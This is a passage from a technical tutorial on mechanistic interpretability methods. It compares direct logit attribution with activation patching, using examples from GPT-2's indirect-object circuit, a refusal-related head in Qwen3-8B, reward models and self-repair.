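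Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant vector that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M(x; a)$ its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ the loss that compares them, the constant is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big).$$

The replacement constant starts as the component's average, and gradient descent then improves it. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants. Any extra damage from another prompt-independent replacement must therefore be spoofing. By this measure, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the damage from replacing the median component with zeros, so a necessity claim based only on zeros deserves suspicion.

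The optimised constant can also miss a component that the model depends on. If an MLP layer writes the same vector on every prompt in the task, the best constant is that vector, so replacing the layer's output has no effect. The same is true of the average over task prompts, and of a matched counterfactual if the layer writes the vector there too. Only replacing the output with zeros would show that the model depends on it, so a claim about a constant contribution should be tested with zeros, despite their faults.

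For most claims about a particular behaviour, the matched counterfactual is the best first choice. It ranks components much as the optimised constant does, needs no fitting, and changes only what differs between the two prompts. Li and Janson object that it doesn't fully remove the component, because the replacement still depends on the prompt. For example, if both prompts share a template, the swapped head still carries information about the template. This is a problem for the claim that the model can't do without the head, but not for the claim that the head carries the difference between "Mary" and "John", because testing that claim requires holding everything else fixed.

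### Activations the model would never produce

Researchers also worry more generally that a replacement may put the model in a state that no real prompt would cause, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such states with three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. The third, distributed alignment search, swaps a learned direction instead of a whole component. With each method, the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural activations are from each other, even where the method predicted behaviour with high accuracy.

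Whole-component swaps weren't among the three, and they avoid part of the problem because the inserted activation is one that the component produces on a real prompt. The component may never produce zeros, and an average may fall between two clusters, where no real activation lies. The combination of activations after a swap can still be unnatural. One head may carry the signal that no name occurs twice while its neighbours carry the signal that "John" does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this incompatibility between an activation and its new context among the reasons a swap can mislead.

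The risk grows with the distance between the prompts, so a pair that differs in one word is safer than a pair that shares only a topic. To check for the problem, a researcher can follow Grant and colleagues and save the residual stream a few layers after the swap, then compare its distance from the streams of ordinary prompts with the usual distance between those streams. If the swapped runs are much farther away than usual, a large necessity score may only mean that the swap disrupted the model's normal processing.

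### Which positions to swap

A head has an activation at every token position, and a swap can replace all of them or only some. Swapping at the final position tests what the head contributes where the model makes its prediction, so it pairs well with direct logit attribution, which also measures only that position. But in the indirect-object task, the heads that detect the repeated name do so at the second "John", several tokens before the end, so a swap at the final position would miss them.

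Swapping at all positions catches these heads, but it can't show where they act. It is sensible to start with this full swap, then repeat the test one position at a time for heads with a clear effect. The effects at single positions may not add up to the effect of the full swap. Sometimes the task suggests which position to test. For example, Vig and colleagues swapped neurons only at the profession because that was the word they had changed.

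When the output is longer than one token, the model also computes activations for the tokens it has already produced. Frank swaps a head at the prompt positions but leaves it running normally on the continuation. While the model processes the second or third word of its answer, the head can still attend to the original prompt and produce the same output as it would have without the swap. The 1.13% necessity of L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B therefore covers only the head's contribution at the prompt positions. Swapping during the continuation as well might give a larger figure.

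### Logit difference or likelihood of a continuation

The logit difference suits tasks where one token decides the answer, which isn't true of refusal. Frank therefore let the model write a short answer to the harmless prompt and measured how likely this exact text was under each condition. The endpoint is the average negative log-likelihood per token,

$$\ell(p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(y_j \mid p,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}),$$

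where $p$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The code feeds in the answer's own earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model would have preferred to write. The necessity and sufficiency formulas stay the same, with $\ell$ in place of $Y$. Vig and colleagues had used the geometric mean of the token probabilities to score two-word continuations such as "was screaming", and $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of that mean.

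This endpoint doesn't require choosing a rival token, so it avoids a source of error in direct logit attribution. But it measures the likelihood of only one text, so a swap can make the model more likely to comply in different words without moving the endpoint much. Log-likelihood also saturates. If a token already has a probability of 99%, no swap can raise its log-likelihood by more than about 0.01 nats.

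The two endpoints respond differently to general damage. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 3.0 on the base prompt and −1.0 on the counterfactual. If a swap damages the model so much that it no longer prefers either name, both differences become 0. The necessity share is then 3.0/4.0, or 75%, and the sufficiency share is 1.0/4.0, or 25%. The swapped component would pass both tests even if it carried no information about the names.

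With Frank's endpoint, damage to the model makes the harmless answer less likely. This lowers the component's necessity score, which is positive only if the answer becomes more likely, but raises its sufficiency score. In a result like Frank's, positive necessity is therefore more trustworthy than positive sufficiency.

Checking the individual logits and running a control swap both help to detect damage. The control swap uses an activation from a third prompt that shares the key fact with the receiving prompt but differs in other ways. If it moves the endpoint as much as the real swap does, the effect has little to do with that fact. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several endpoints for every run, since this takes almost no extra compute once the run is complete. If the endpoints give conflicting results, they trust the logit difference most.

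### The counterfactual determines what a swap can find

As the Merkel and Biden prompts showed, a swap can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways of altering an indirect-object sentence, each of which exposes different components. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some of the options are:

| Names in the counterfactual | What changes | What stays the same |
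|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | The answer and its place in the sentence | A name occurs twice |
| John, Mary … Mary | The answer | Its place, and the repetition |
| Mary, John … Alice | The repetition | The first two names |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the names and the repetition | The template |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much this choice affects the results. They ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by necessity over 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in the last row of the table, so no name occurred twice. Head L5H5 (layer 5, head 5) ranked second, and swapping it lowered the logit difference by 1.082 on average. When they instead exchanged the two names with each other, L5H5 fell out of the top 26, the number of heads in the circuit that Wang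 and colleagues identified.

L5H5 is an induction head, which responds to a repeated token by attending to what followed its earlier occurrence. In this task it helps pass along the position of the repeated name. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence preserves the pattern of repetition, so the head's activation should barely change, and swapping it in reveals little about the head's role. If the sentence instead contains three unrelated names, no name repeats, so swapping in the activation removes the signal.

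Both results are correct. L5H5 matters for recognising that a name has occurred twice, but much less for determining which of the two names fills which role once the model has that pattern. From the second experiment alone, a reader could easily conclude that the model doesn't need L5H5 for the task.

More distant counterfactuals expose more components but make each score depend more on the state of the rest of the model, so the most different counterfactual isn't always the best choice. With unrelated names, L5H5 had a necessity of 1.082 but a sufficiency of only 0.020, because the head is of little use unless the rest of the model has also processed a repeated name. Across all heads, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings was 0.919 when the counterfactual exchanged the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated ones.

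Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes for exploring, which help identify what a component tracks, and broad changes for confirming a finished circuit. A broad change is the safer test of a claim that a component is unnecessary.

### Whether a swap can show necessity

Joshi and colleagues doubt that experiments like these can establish necessity. They use Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. In their view, activation patching supports claims about the effects of interventions, but a claim of necessity is counterfactual, and they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

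Vig and colleagues had already pointed out that researchers, unlike doctors, can rerun the same case under any intervention. This seems right, though incomplete. For example, Joshi and colleagues give "the intervention would have caused refusal" as a typical counterfactual statement about one run, and anyone with the model's weights can check it by making the intervention.

The rerun tests only the replacement and the pair of prompts that the researcher chose, which is the harder part of their objection.

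Running the test in both directions helps somewhat, because comparing the two results can distinguish Heimersheim and Nanda's AND gates from their OR gates. But both directions use the same pair of prompts, so they can miss the same components. If the counterfactual had only swapped the names, L5H5 would have looked unimportant for the task in either direction. Adding a second counterfactual therefore addresses Joshi and colleagues' concern better than adding a second direction.

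Someone who wants to call a head necessary for a behaviour, and not just important on average, should report the proportion of pairs in which the swap reduced that behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a confidence interval for each head's average effect, from which one can calculate the standard deviation across pairs. L5H5's necessity averages 1.08 with a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the model probably relies on the head in nearly all of the sentences. L10H0, a head that copies the answer to the output, averages 0.38 with a standard deviation of about 0.60. Its average is clearly above zero, but on many sentences the swap must have made little difference or even helped the model.

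## Why a component can write little to the output and still be necessary

A head can score close to zero on direct logit attribution (DLA) even when swapping its output in an interchange intervention removes much of the model's behaviour. Both measurements can be correct, and a short formula gives the exact difference between them.

### Splitting the effect of a swap

Let $z$ be the residual stream at the final token position after the last layer, $\sigma$ its scale, and $w = \gamma \odot d$ the difference vector combined with the learned scaling factors. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit difference on the base prompt is

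$$Y = \frac{z\cdot w}{\sigma}.$$

Now give component $h$ its counterfactual activation. Its output at the final position changes by $\Delta x_h$. Earlier components stay as they were, but every later component $j$ can respond, and its output then changes by some $\Delta x_j$. With primes for the values in the swapped run,

$$Y' - Y = \underbrace{\frac{\Delta x_h\cdot w}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\text{ after }h}\frac{\Delta x_j\cdot w}{\sigma}}_{\text{responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{Y'\left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right)}_{\text{rescaling}}.$$

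The derivation starts from the new stream, which is $z$ plus all the changes. Projecting it at the old scale gives $Y$ plus the direct and response parts. The model instead divides by the new scale $\sigma'$, and correcting for that adds the rescaling part. The necessity score defined earlier is the same quantity with its sign reversed.

DLA measures only the direct part of the swap's effect. If a researcher scores the component on both prompts using the base prompt's scale $\sigma$, the two scores differ by exactly $\Delta x_h \cdot w/\sigma$. Later components respond to the swap only when someone runs it, so projecting the outputs saved from the base run can't reveal those responses.

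In the earlier toy model, head A scored 3, but removing it lowered the logit difference by 3.55, from 2 to −1.55. The rescaling part accounts for the extra 0.55. The direct part is −3, and no other component responds. The scale falls from 3 to 1.94, so the rescaling part is −1.55 × (1 − 1.94/3), or about −0.55. Removing one head from a large model usually changes the scale much less.

Saving all the component outputs during the swapped run lets us compute the three parts without another run. The parts show which components directly changed the logits, but not how the change reached those components. If head A alters head B, which alters head C, and only C writes toward the answer, then only C appears in the response part.

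A component that acts only before the final position has exactly zero direct effect on the logit difference. Even at the final position, a component can easily write a large vector with almost no direct effect, because the logit difference depends on only one direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream. A vector pointing in a random direction has on average about 3% of its length along that direction, and the rest can carry signals to later components.

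### How one head acts through another

In symbols, the weighted average that an attention head computes at position $i$ is

$$x_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\,(q_i\cdot k_j).$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, a vector that the head computes from the stream at the current position. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ come from the stream at position $j$. The match between query and key determines how much attention position $j$ gets, and the value determines what the head copies from there. (The formula leaves out a constant that divides the dot product.)

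An earlier component can therefore change where a later head attends by changing the head's query or keys, and change what the head copies by changing its values.

Suppose a late head copies names, and full attention to a name adds 5 to that name's logit. With attention of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the late head contributes 5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2.5 to the logit difference. If an earlier head changes the late head's query so that the attention becomes 0.2 on "Mary" and 0.5 on "John", the contribution becomes 5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −1.5. The logit difference falls by 4, although the earlier head wrote nothing that directly favours either name.

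An attention head can also affect the output indirectly, through a later MLP layer. A neuron in that layer can stay almost inactive until its input passes a threshold, so a small signal from the head can make it produce a large output.

### A trigger and a carrier

The smallest circuit with this property has two components, a trigger and a carrier. It has no normalisation, to keep the arithmetic simple. The trigger writes 1 along a direction that the unembedding ignores. The carrier reads that number and writes four times as much along the answer direction. On the counterfactual prompt, the trigger writes 0, so the carrier does too.

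| Component | DLA on the base prompt | Direct part of the swap | Responses | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Carrier | 4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Swapping either component removes the model's entire logit difference of 4, but DLA attributes all of it to the carrier. Someone who tested only components with high DLA scores would never test the trigger.

The two necessity scores add up to 8, twice the gap between the prompts, because the same effect passes through both components. Swapping both together causes a drop of 4, the same as swapping either one alone. In a chain of ten components, each could have a necessity share of 100%, so a large share doesn't mean the component does most of the computation.

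The trigger in this circuit is also sufficient, since restoring it on the counterfactual prompt makes the carrier write 4. It would not be sufficient if the carrier instead wrote 4 × trigger × helper, where the helper is another early component that writes 1 on the base prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Swapping the trigger on the base prompt would still lower the carrier's output from 4 to 0, but restoring it on the counterfactual prompt would give 4 × 1 × 0 = 0, because the helper's signal is missing.

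Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction between a component and the rest of the model as the component's necessity minus its sufficiency. In this second version, the trigger's interaction is 4, so all of its necessity depends on what other components are doing.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-documented natural example comes from GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object behaviour backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching. To measure a head's direct effect, they ran the base prompt but replaced that head's activation with its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. They froze every other attention head at its base value, so only the MLP layers and the normalisation could change. This measure is slightly broader than the direct part above because it includes routes through MLP layers.

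Projection and path patching usually give similar results for the direct route. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares them on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The two methods' results differed mainly in magnitude, both for whole components and for the most important neurons of MLP layer 10. So when a DLA score is far from the effect of a full swap, the reason is unlikely to be a bad measurement of the direct route.

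In the indirect-object task, only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and for the heads that influence those in turn. In the example where John gives Mary a drink, the circuit works as follows:

1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
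2. At the second "John", induction heads find that token, and duplicate-token heads find the first "John" itself. Both record where the repeated name first occurred.
3. At the final token, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record from the second "John".
4. They change the name movers' queries so that the name movers avoid "John".
5. The name movers attend to "Mary" and write it.

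The table combines these roles with the swap results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who used sentences with three unrelated names as counterfactuals. Effects are average changes in the logit difference, which is normally about 3.5. Each range covers all the heads in the group.

| Heads | What they change | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2) | Keys of the induction heads | 0.06 to 0.45 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
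| Duplicate-token (3) | Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.17 to 0.54 | −0.14 to 0.00 |
| Induction (4) | Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.11 to 1.08 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| S-inhibition (4) | Queries of the name movers | 0.51 to 1.21 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Name mover (3) | The logits | −0.47 to 0.38 | 0.82 to 2.58 |

The four most necessary of the model's 144 heads are three S-inhibition heads and the induction head L5H5. None of them has a large direct effect. The name mover L9H9 is the most sufficient head but only the twelfth most necessary, partly because other components respond when it changes.

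The S-inhibition heads are the clearest example of components that affect the output mainly through other heads. They act at the final position, so they could write directly to the logits, yet their direct effect is small. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all four heads with activations from sentences in which Mary was the repeated name. The name movers then attended to "John" and copied it instead of "Mary". The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

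Further swaps separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads carry: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99. The position signal matters more, but DLA can't detect it because a position in the sentence has no token of its own in the vocabulary.

The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads have almost no sufficiency, as in the version of the toy circuit with a helper. Here, the helper is the way the other heads respond to a repeated name.

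If these early heads work through the S-inhibition heads, they should matter less once the S-inhibition heads have been swapped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by swapping heads in pairs. L5H5 has a necessity of 1.08 when swapped alone, but only about 0.58 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 has already been swapped. The earlier head's necessity fell in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an earlier head in the table, though some of the reductions were tiny. For L5H5, the reductions from the four S-inhibition heads add up to 1.01, nearly its whole necessity. This sum fits the proposed route well, but it is only suggestive because swapping all four together could have a different effect.

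### Refusal in Qwen3-8B

Frank proposes a similar arrangement for refusal, where the evidence is weaker. The proposed trigger is L17.H17, the head that DLA ranked 292nd on the full set of 120 prompt pairs. DLA had ranked it 149th on a first set of 24 pairs, where the highest-ranked head was in the model's last layer.

The head's attention pattern fits the role of a trigger, because it concentrates on the politically relevant word in sensitive prompts but attends to punctuation in harmless prompts with the same syntax. The later heads that Frank examined mostly attend to formatting and position tokens, so they seem to depend on an earlier component for information about the topic.

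Frank tested this dependence by setting L17.H17's output to zero, rerunning the model and recomputing the DLA scores of six later heads. This measures individual terms of the response part almost directly. Five of the six scores fell. L22.H7 had the largest drop, 0.028 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.037). The intervals for two of the other drops barely excluded zero, and Frank did not adjust the intervals for the number of heads tested. The sixth score rose by 0.018, which offset about 30% of the combined fall in the other five.

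Frank repeated the analysis in two other models, where the strongest candidates were also in intermediate layers:

| Model | Proposed trigger | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads whose direct score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In each model, one of the later heads clearly changed in the opposite direction, so the proposed triggers don't simply switch on everything after them.

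Removing any head disturbs the model somewhat, so for comparison Frank also removed ten random heads from similar depths on 20 of the Qwen pairs. Removing L17.H17 lowered the later heads' scores by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for the random heads and 7.7% for the most disruptive of them. L17.H17 stands out, but removing a random head produces, on average, more than a third of the same effect.

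Rescaling can also make a head appear to respond. In Gemma, Frank recomputed the scores of two heads in layers before the proposed trigger. Their outputs can't have changed, but the change in the final normalisation lowered one score by 0.0010 and raised the other by 0.0004, and both intervals excluded zero. The two later heads whose scores fell had larger drops, of 0.0049 and 0.0097, so rescaling probably explains only a small part of those results. A researcher can avoid the problem by using the original run's scale for both sets of scores.

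The evidence supports the main conclusion that DLA alone would have missed L17.H17, but not the stronger conclusion that L17.H17 matters more than the heads DLA ranks highly. Frank swapped activations in only ten heads, chosen by a separate screening step, so most of the 291 heads ranked above L17.H17 were never tested for necessity, and some could be more necessary than L17.H17.

L17.H17 supplies under 1% of the direct attribution and accounts for 1.13% of the gap in the likelihood of the harmless answer. These percentages are measured on different endpoints, but both are compatible with a head of modest importance, since an average head would supply less than 0.1% of the attribution. The evidence that L17.H17 works as a trigger comes mainly from how later heads respond when it is removed.

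None of this shows that the model would stop refusing without the head. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the unmodified model and 32 in 33 after Frank removed L13.H7. A sample of this size can't rule out a drop of about 15 percentage points, but it gives no sign that refusal depends on that one head. Qwen3-8B rarely refuses political questions of this kind. An automated count found 9 refusals among 120 sensitive prompts, so L17.H17's necessity score mostly reflects how likely the model was to give the harmless answer, not whether it refused.

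### Comparing the two rankings across a whole model

Frank's study compares the two measurements for a few selected heads. Measuring both for every component and correlating the results would better test how well DLA predicts necessity.

*reward-lens* does this for two models that grade answers, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, which gives 64 components when the heads of a layer count as one. The experiment swaps each component's activation between a better and a worse answer and compares the size of the effect with the size of the component's direct contribution to the grade. The rank correlations were:

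| Category of prompt | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation is calculated across 64 components for a single pair of answers, so it can't show how another pair would behave. Even the correlation of −0.445, with a p-value of 0.0002, doesn't show that the relationship is generally negative. A safer conclusion is that the six examples gave no sign of a strong positive relationship.

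On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but swapping the late MLP layers had almost no effect. The largest swap effects came from the first two MLP layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

*reward-lens* attributes the weak effects of late layers to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for the missing layer. This explanation can't hold for the last MLP layer, because no component comes after it. The effect of swapping it therefore has no response part, only direct and rescaling parts.

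If the layer's direct contribution is large but its swap effect is close to zero, one likely reason is that the layer writes much the same thing for both answers. Another is that the swap missed the final position, because the software copies activations only up to the length of the shorter answer. Rescaling may also have happened to cancel the direct contribution. The first two explanations concern the choice of measurement and don't require a hidden circuit, so they are worth checking first when DLA and patching give different results for a model's last layer.

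Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize then Distill*, gives a more detailed comparison. Qwen3-14B reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, then writes the codes that apply, such as N18.9, one character at a time, starting with a letter that indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy took ten of these first-letter decisions from one summary and tested all 1,600 heads at each. Each test replaced a head's output at that position with its average over the whole text and measured the fall in the log-odds of the chosen letter against all the others. This ablation uses an average where an interchange intervention uses the output from a matched prompt, but later components respond in the same way.

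The correlation between DLA and the measured effects was about zero, ranging from −0.11 to +0.07.

A programming error then produced an unplanned experiment. Saha Roy was also using a faster estimate of each head's effect, which multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient (the rate at which the log-odds respond to small changes in that output). The code mistakenly cut the gradient's paths through later attention layers, leaving only the direct path. Correcting the error restored them:

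| Estimate | Correlation with measured effect | Share of the true top 20's effect that its own top 20 captured |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, direct path only | 0.36 | 48% |
| Gradient, later attention included | 0.84 | 92% |

Both versions used the same heads, decisions and basic method, so the improvement comes from the indirect paths. Noise is also unlikely to explain DLA's poor result. Most heads had effects too small to distinguish from random variation between runs, which lowers any correlation, but this affected the corrected gradient estimate too.

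Ten decisions about one patient are weak evidence for a general claim, and DLA did better in a larger test of 1,959 decisions between two similar codes, such as N18.9 after the model had already mentioned N18.1. For the heads whose effects Saha Roy measured exactly, DLA scores had a median rank correlation of 0.40 with those effects, compared with 0.69 or more for the gradient estimate. DLA was therefore somewhat useful for this kind of decision, although its scores were typically about a quarter as large as the measured effects.

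Direct logit attribution did best on heads in the last layer, as expected from the formula. It ranked L39H12 above L39H10 (0.33 and 0.20), the same order as their measured effects (0.63 and 0.31). It did badly on L30H11, nine layers earlier, which scored 0.05 but had an effect of 0.27. This head attends to the similar code that the model mentioned earlier, and most of its influence passes through later layers.

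### Necessary for the task, or necessary for everything

In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, patching finds important early components that DLA misses. But an early component can also score as necessary simply because everything later depends on it, so a gap between the two measurements doesn't always mean that DLA has missed an important component.

The trigger-and-carrier circuit might also have an input component that passes the identity of the current word to the trigger. Replacing this component's output with nonsense would cause the full drop of 4, the same as replacing the trigger's output, but it would also ruin the model's arithmetic, grammar and French. The component is necessary for the behaviour without being specific to it, and a necessity score can't distinguish it from a component that is both.

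The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small is one such component. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the indirect-object task after they removed any single MLP layer except the first. That layer processes every token before the later layers do, so this result isn't evidence that it specialises in indirect objects.

The Skywork results look similar. Swapping the first MLP layer moved the grade by 30.31, while the average difference between better and worse answers in that category was 6.4. Swapping every component, along with the input, would turn one answer into the other and move the grade by exactly the difference between them. Swapping one layer moved it by nearly five times the average difference, so the swap probably did more than transfer the preference, even if the pair was unusual.

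The two answers consist of different words, so the swap combines one word's embedding with the first layer's output for an unrelated word at the same position, a mixture that no real text would produce.

An early position in the network isn't evidence against a component, though. The duplicate-token head L3H0 has a quite specific role despite being in the fourth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Further testing distinguishes it from the first MLP layer.

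Wang and colleagues tested the duplicate-token and induction heads this way. They first inserted activations from sentences in which the repeated name was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. When they instead inserted activations from sentences with different names in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore mattered specifically for the position of the repeated name, since general damage from the swaps should have hurt the model in both cases.

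One can also measure the same component where the behaviour is absent. Saha Roy repeated the ablations at random points in the model's reasoning where it wasn't choosing a code, and scored a random letter as if it were the answer. The 16 heads with the largest effects there averaged 0.16 nats, compared with 0.26 for the top 16 at real first-letter decisions. An effect of 0.16 at a real decision could therefore come from a head that generally shifts the scores of letters. Saha Roy subtracted each head's average effect at the random points before ranking the heads, so heads with the same influence everywhere dropped out.

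If a head's supposed role depends on particular tokens, a researcher can also test that role by blocking only the head's attention to those tokens. Blocking L30H11's attention to the earlier mentions of the similar code removed the head's entire effect on the decision, while blocking its attention to a matched set of other tokens removed none of it.

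## Why removing a strong writer may change little

Heads can also score high on direct logit attribution (DLA) and still be almost dispensable. For example, removing GPT-2 small's three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. This can happen because a swap's effect has direct, response and rescaling parts. If the response of later components or the rescaling opposes the direct part, it can cancel most of the loss.

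### A carrier with a backup

Take the trigger-and-carrier circuit and add a backup that writes only what the carrier fails to write:

$$\text{carrier} = 4\times\text{trigger}, \qquad \text{backup} = \max(0,\; 4\times\text{trigger} - \text{carrier}).$$

On the base prompt, the trigger writes 1, the carrier writes 4, and the backup writes 0. On the counterfactual prompt, all three write 0.

| Swapped | DLA on the base prompt | Necessity | Sufficiency |
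|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Carrier | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier and backup together | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Swapping the carrier directly lowers the logit difference by 4, but the backup then adds 4, so the difference stays at 4. Swapping both together lowers it by the full 4, because the backup is fixed at its counterfactual value of 0. The carrier still passes the sufficiency test, because restoring it on the counterfactual prompt adds 4 while the backup writes max(0, 0 − 4) = 0.

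The backup scores 0 on all three measures, so testing components one at a time would not find it. A backup that wrote the plain difference, without the maximum, would hide the carrier too. It would write −4 in the sufficiency test and cancel the carrier's output, so the carrier would score 0 in both directions.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure it as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3, which is the sum of the response and rescaling parts.

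### Backup heads

In the first well-known case, from 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and searched again for heads that affect the logits directly. They picked the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the original name movers, while the others attended to both names or mainly to "John". They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

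A year later, McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Over 1,209 factual prompts, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit when the removed layer was near the middle of the model. Dropout therefore isn't required for self-repair, although it could still contribute in GPT-2.

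More recent measurements complicate the idea that backup heads matter only when other heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how necessary each backup head was, once with the three name movers intact and once with all three swapped. They did the same for L10H7, a "negative name mover", which normally lowers the logit of the name it attends to.

| Head | Necessity, name movers intact | Necessity, name movers swapped |
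|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 behave like name movers, but their effect barely changes when the actual name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues selected backup heads by their effect after the removal, not by how much that effect grew, so a head that had always made a small contribution could qualify.

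L10H7 shows the largest response, with its necessity rising by 1.52, compared with a combined 1.06 for the eight backup heads. These changes may overlap, because each comes from a separate test. Still, they suggest that much of the repair comes from L10H7 no longer opposing the right answer, and less from other heads starting to support it.

### Erasure

L10H7's behaviour is close to erasure, in which a later component deletes some of what an earlier one wrote. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7. DLA gives the early component a score of 1, but removing that component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

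McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that erasure and backup can look identical in a single swap, because removing the component leaves the output unchanged in both cases. In the model, a component writes $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the later response. With complete erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so $y$ is 0 whatever the component writes. With complete backup, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to 0, so $y$ stays at $u$.

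Erasure and backup have opposite implications for a claim about the component. Its output never reached the logits if it was erased, but did reach them if there was a backup, which would have supplied the same thing if the component had been removed. Saving the later components' outputs distinguishes the cases. An eraser's score is negative in the ordinary run and moves towards zero after the swap, whereas a backup's score starts near zero and becomes positive.

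The clearest demonstration that erasure can mislead DLA comes from GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, tracked how much of the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, remained in the residual stream. If $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is another vector, their measure is

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

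which is 1 when $a$ contains all of $b$ and 0 when it contains none. Over 300 prompts, the stream's value stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, then fell to about 0. Six of those heads together wrote −0.903 times the original output. When Dao and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from what these heads copy, the deletion mostly stopped, so the heads were responding to L0H2 itself.

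The next test used four prompts on which L0H2 had a substantial DLA score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Replacing L0H2's input with unrelated text left its scores nearly unchanged, so the head can't have been using the word "top" to predict "bottom". Its output happened to point towards the right token, and later heads removed most of that output.

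Subtracting the DLA score on a counterfactual prompt would have exposed this example, because L0H2 writes much the same thing on both prompts, but it would miss the erasure of a signal that differs between them. Detecting that requires looking for later components whose scores cancel the writer's. Across roughly 30,000 token positions, L0H2's score had a correlation of only −0.159 with the six heads' total score, because the heads also do other work, which hides the cancellation. When Dao and colleagues counted only the part of the heads' output that came from L0H2, the correlation strengthened to −0.716.

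### Repair by rescaling

Some self-repair involves no later head or MLP layer at all. Suppose a head in the last layer changes its output and nothing afterwards responds except the final normalisation. With $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for the scale before and after, and $D_h$ for the direct part of the change, the effect on a logit $Y$ is

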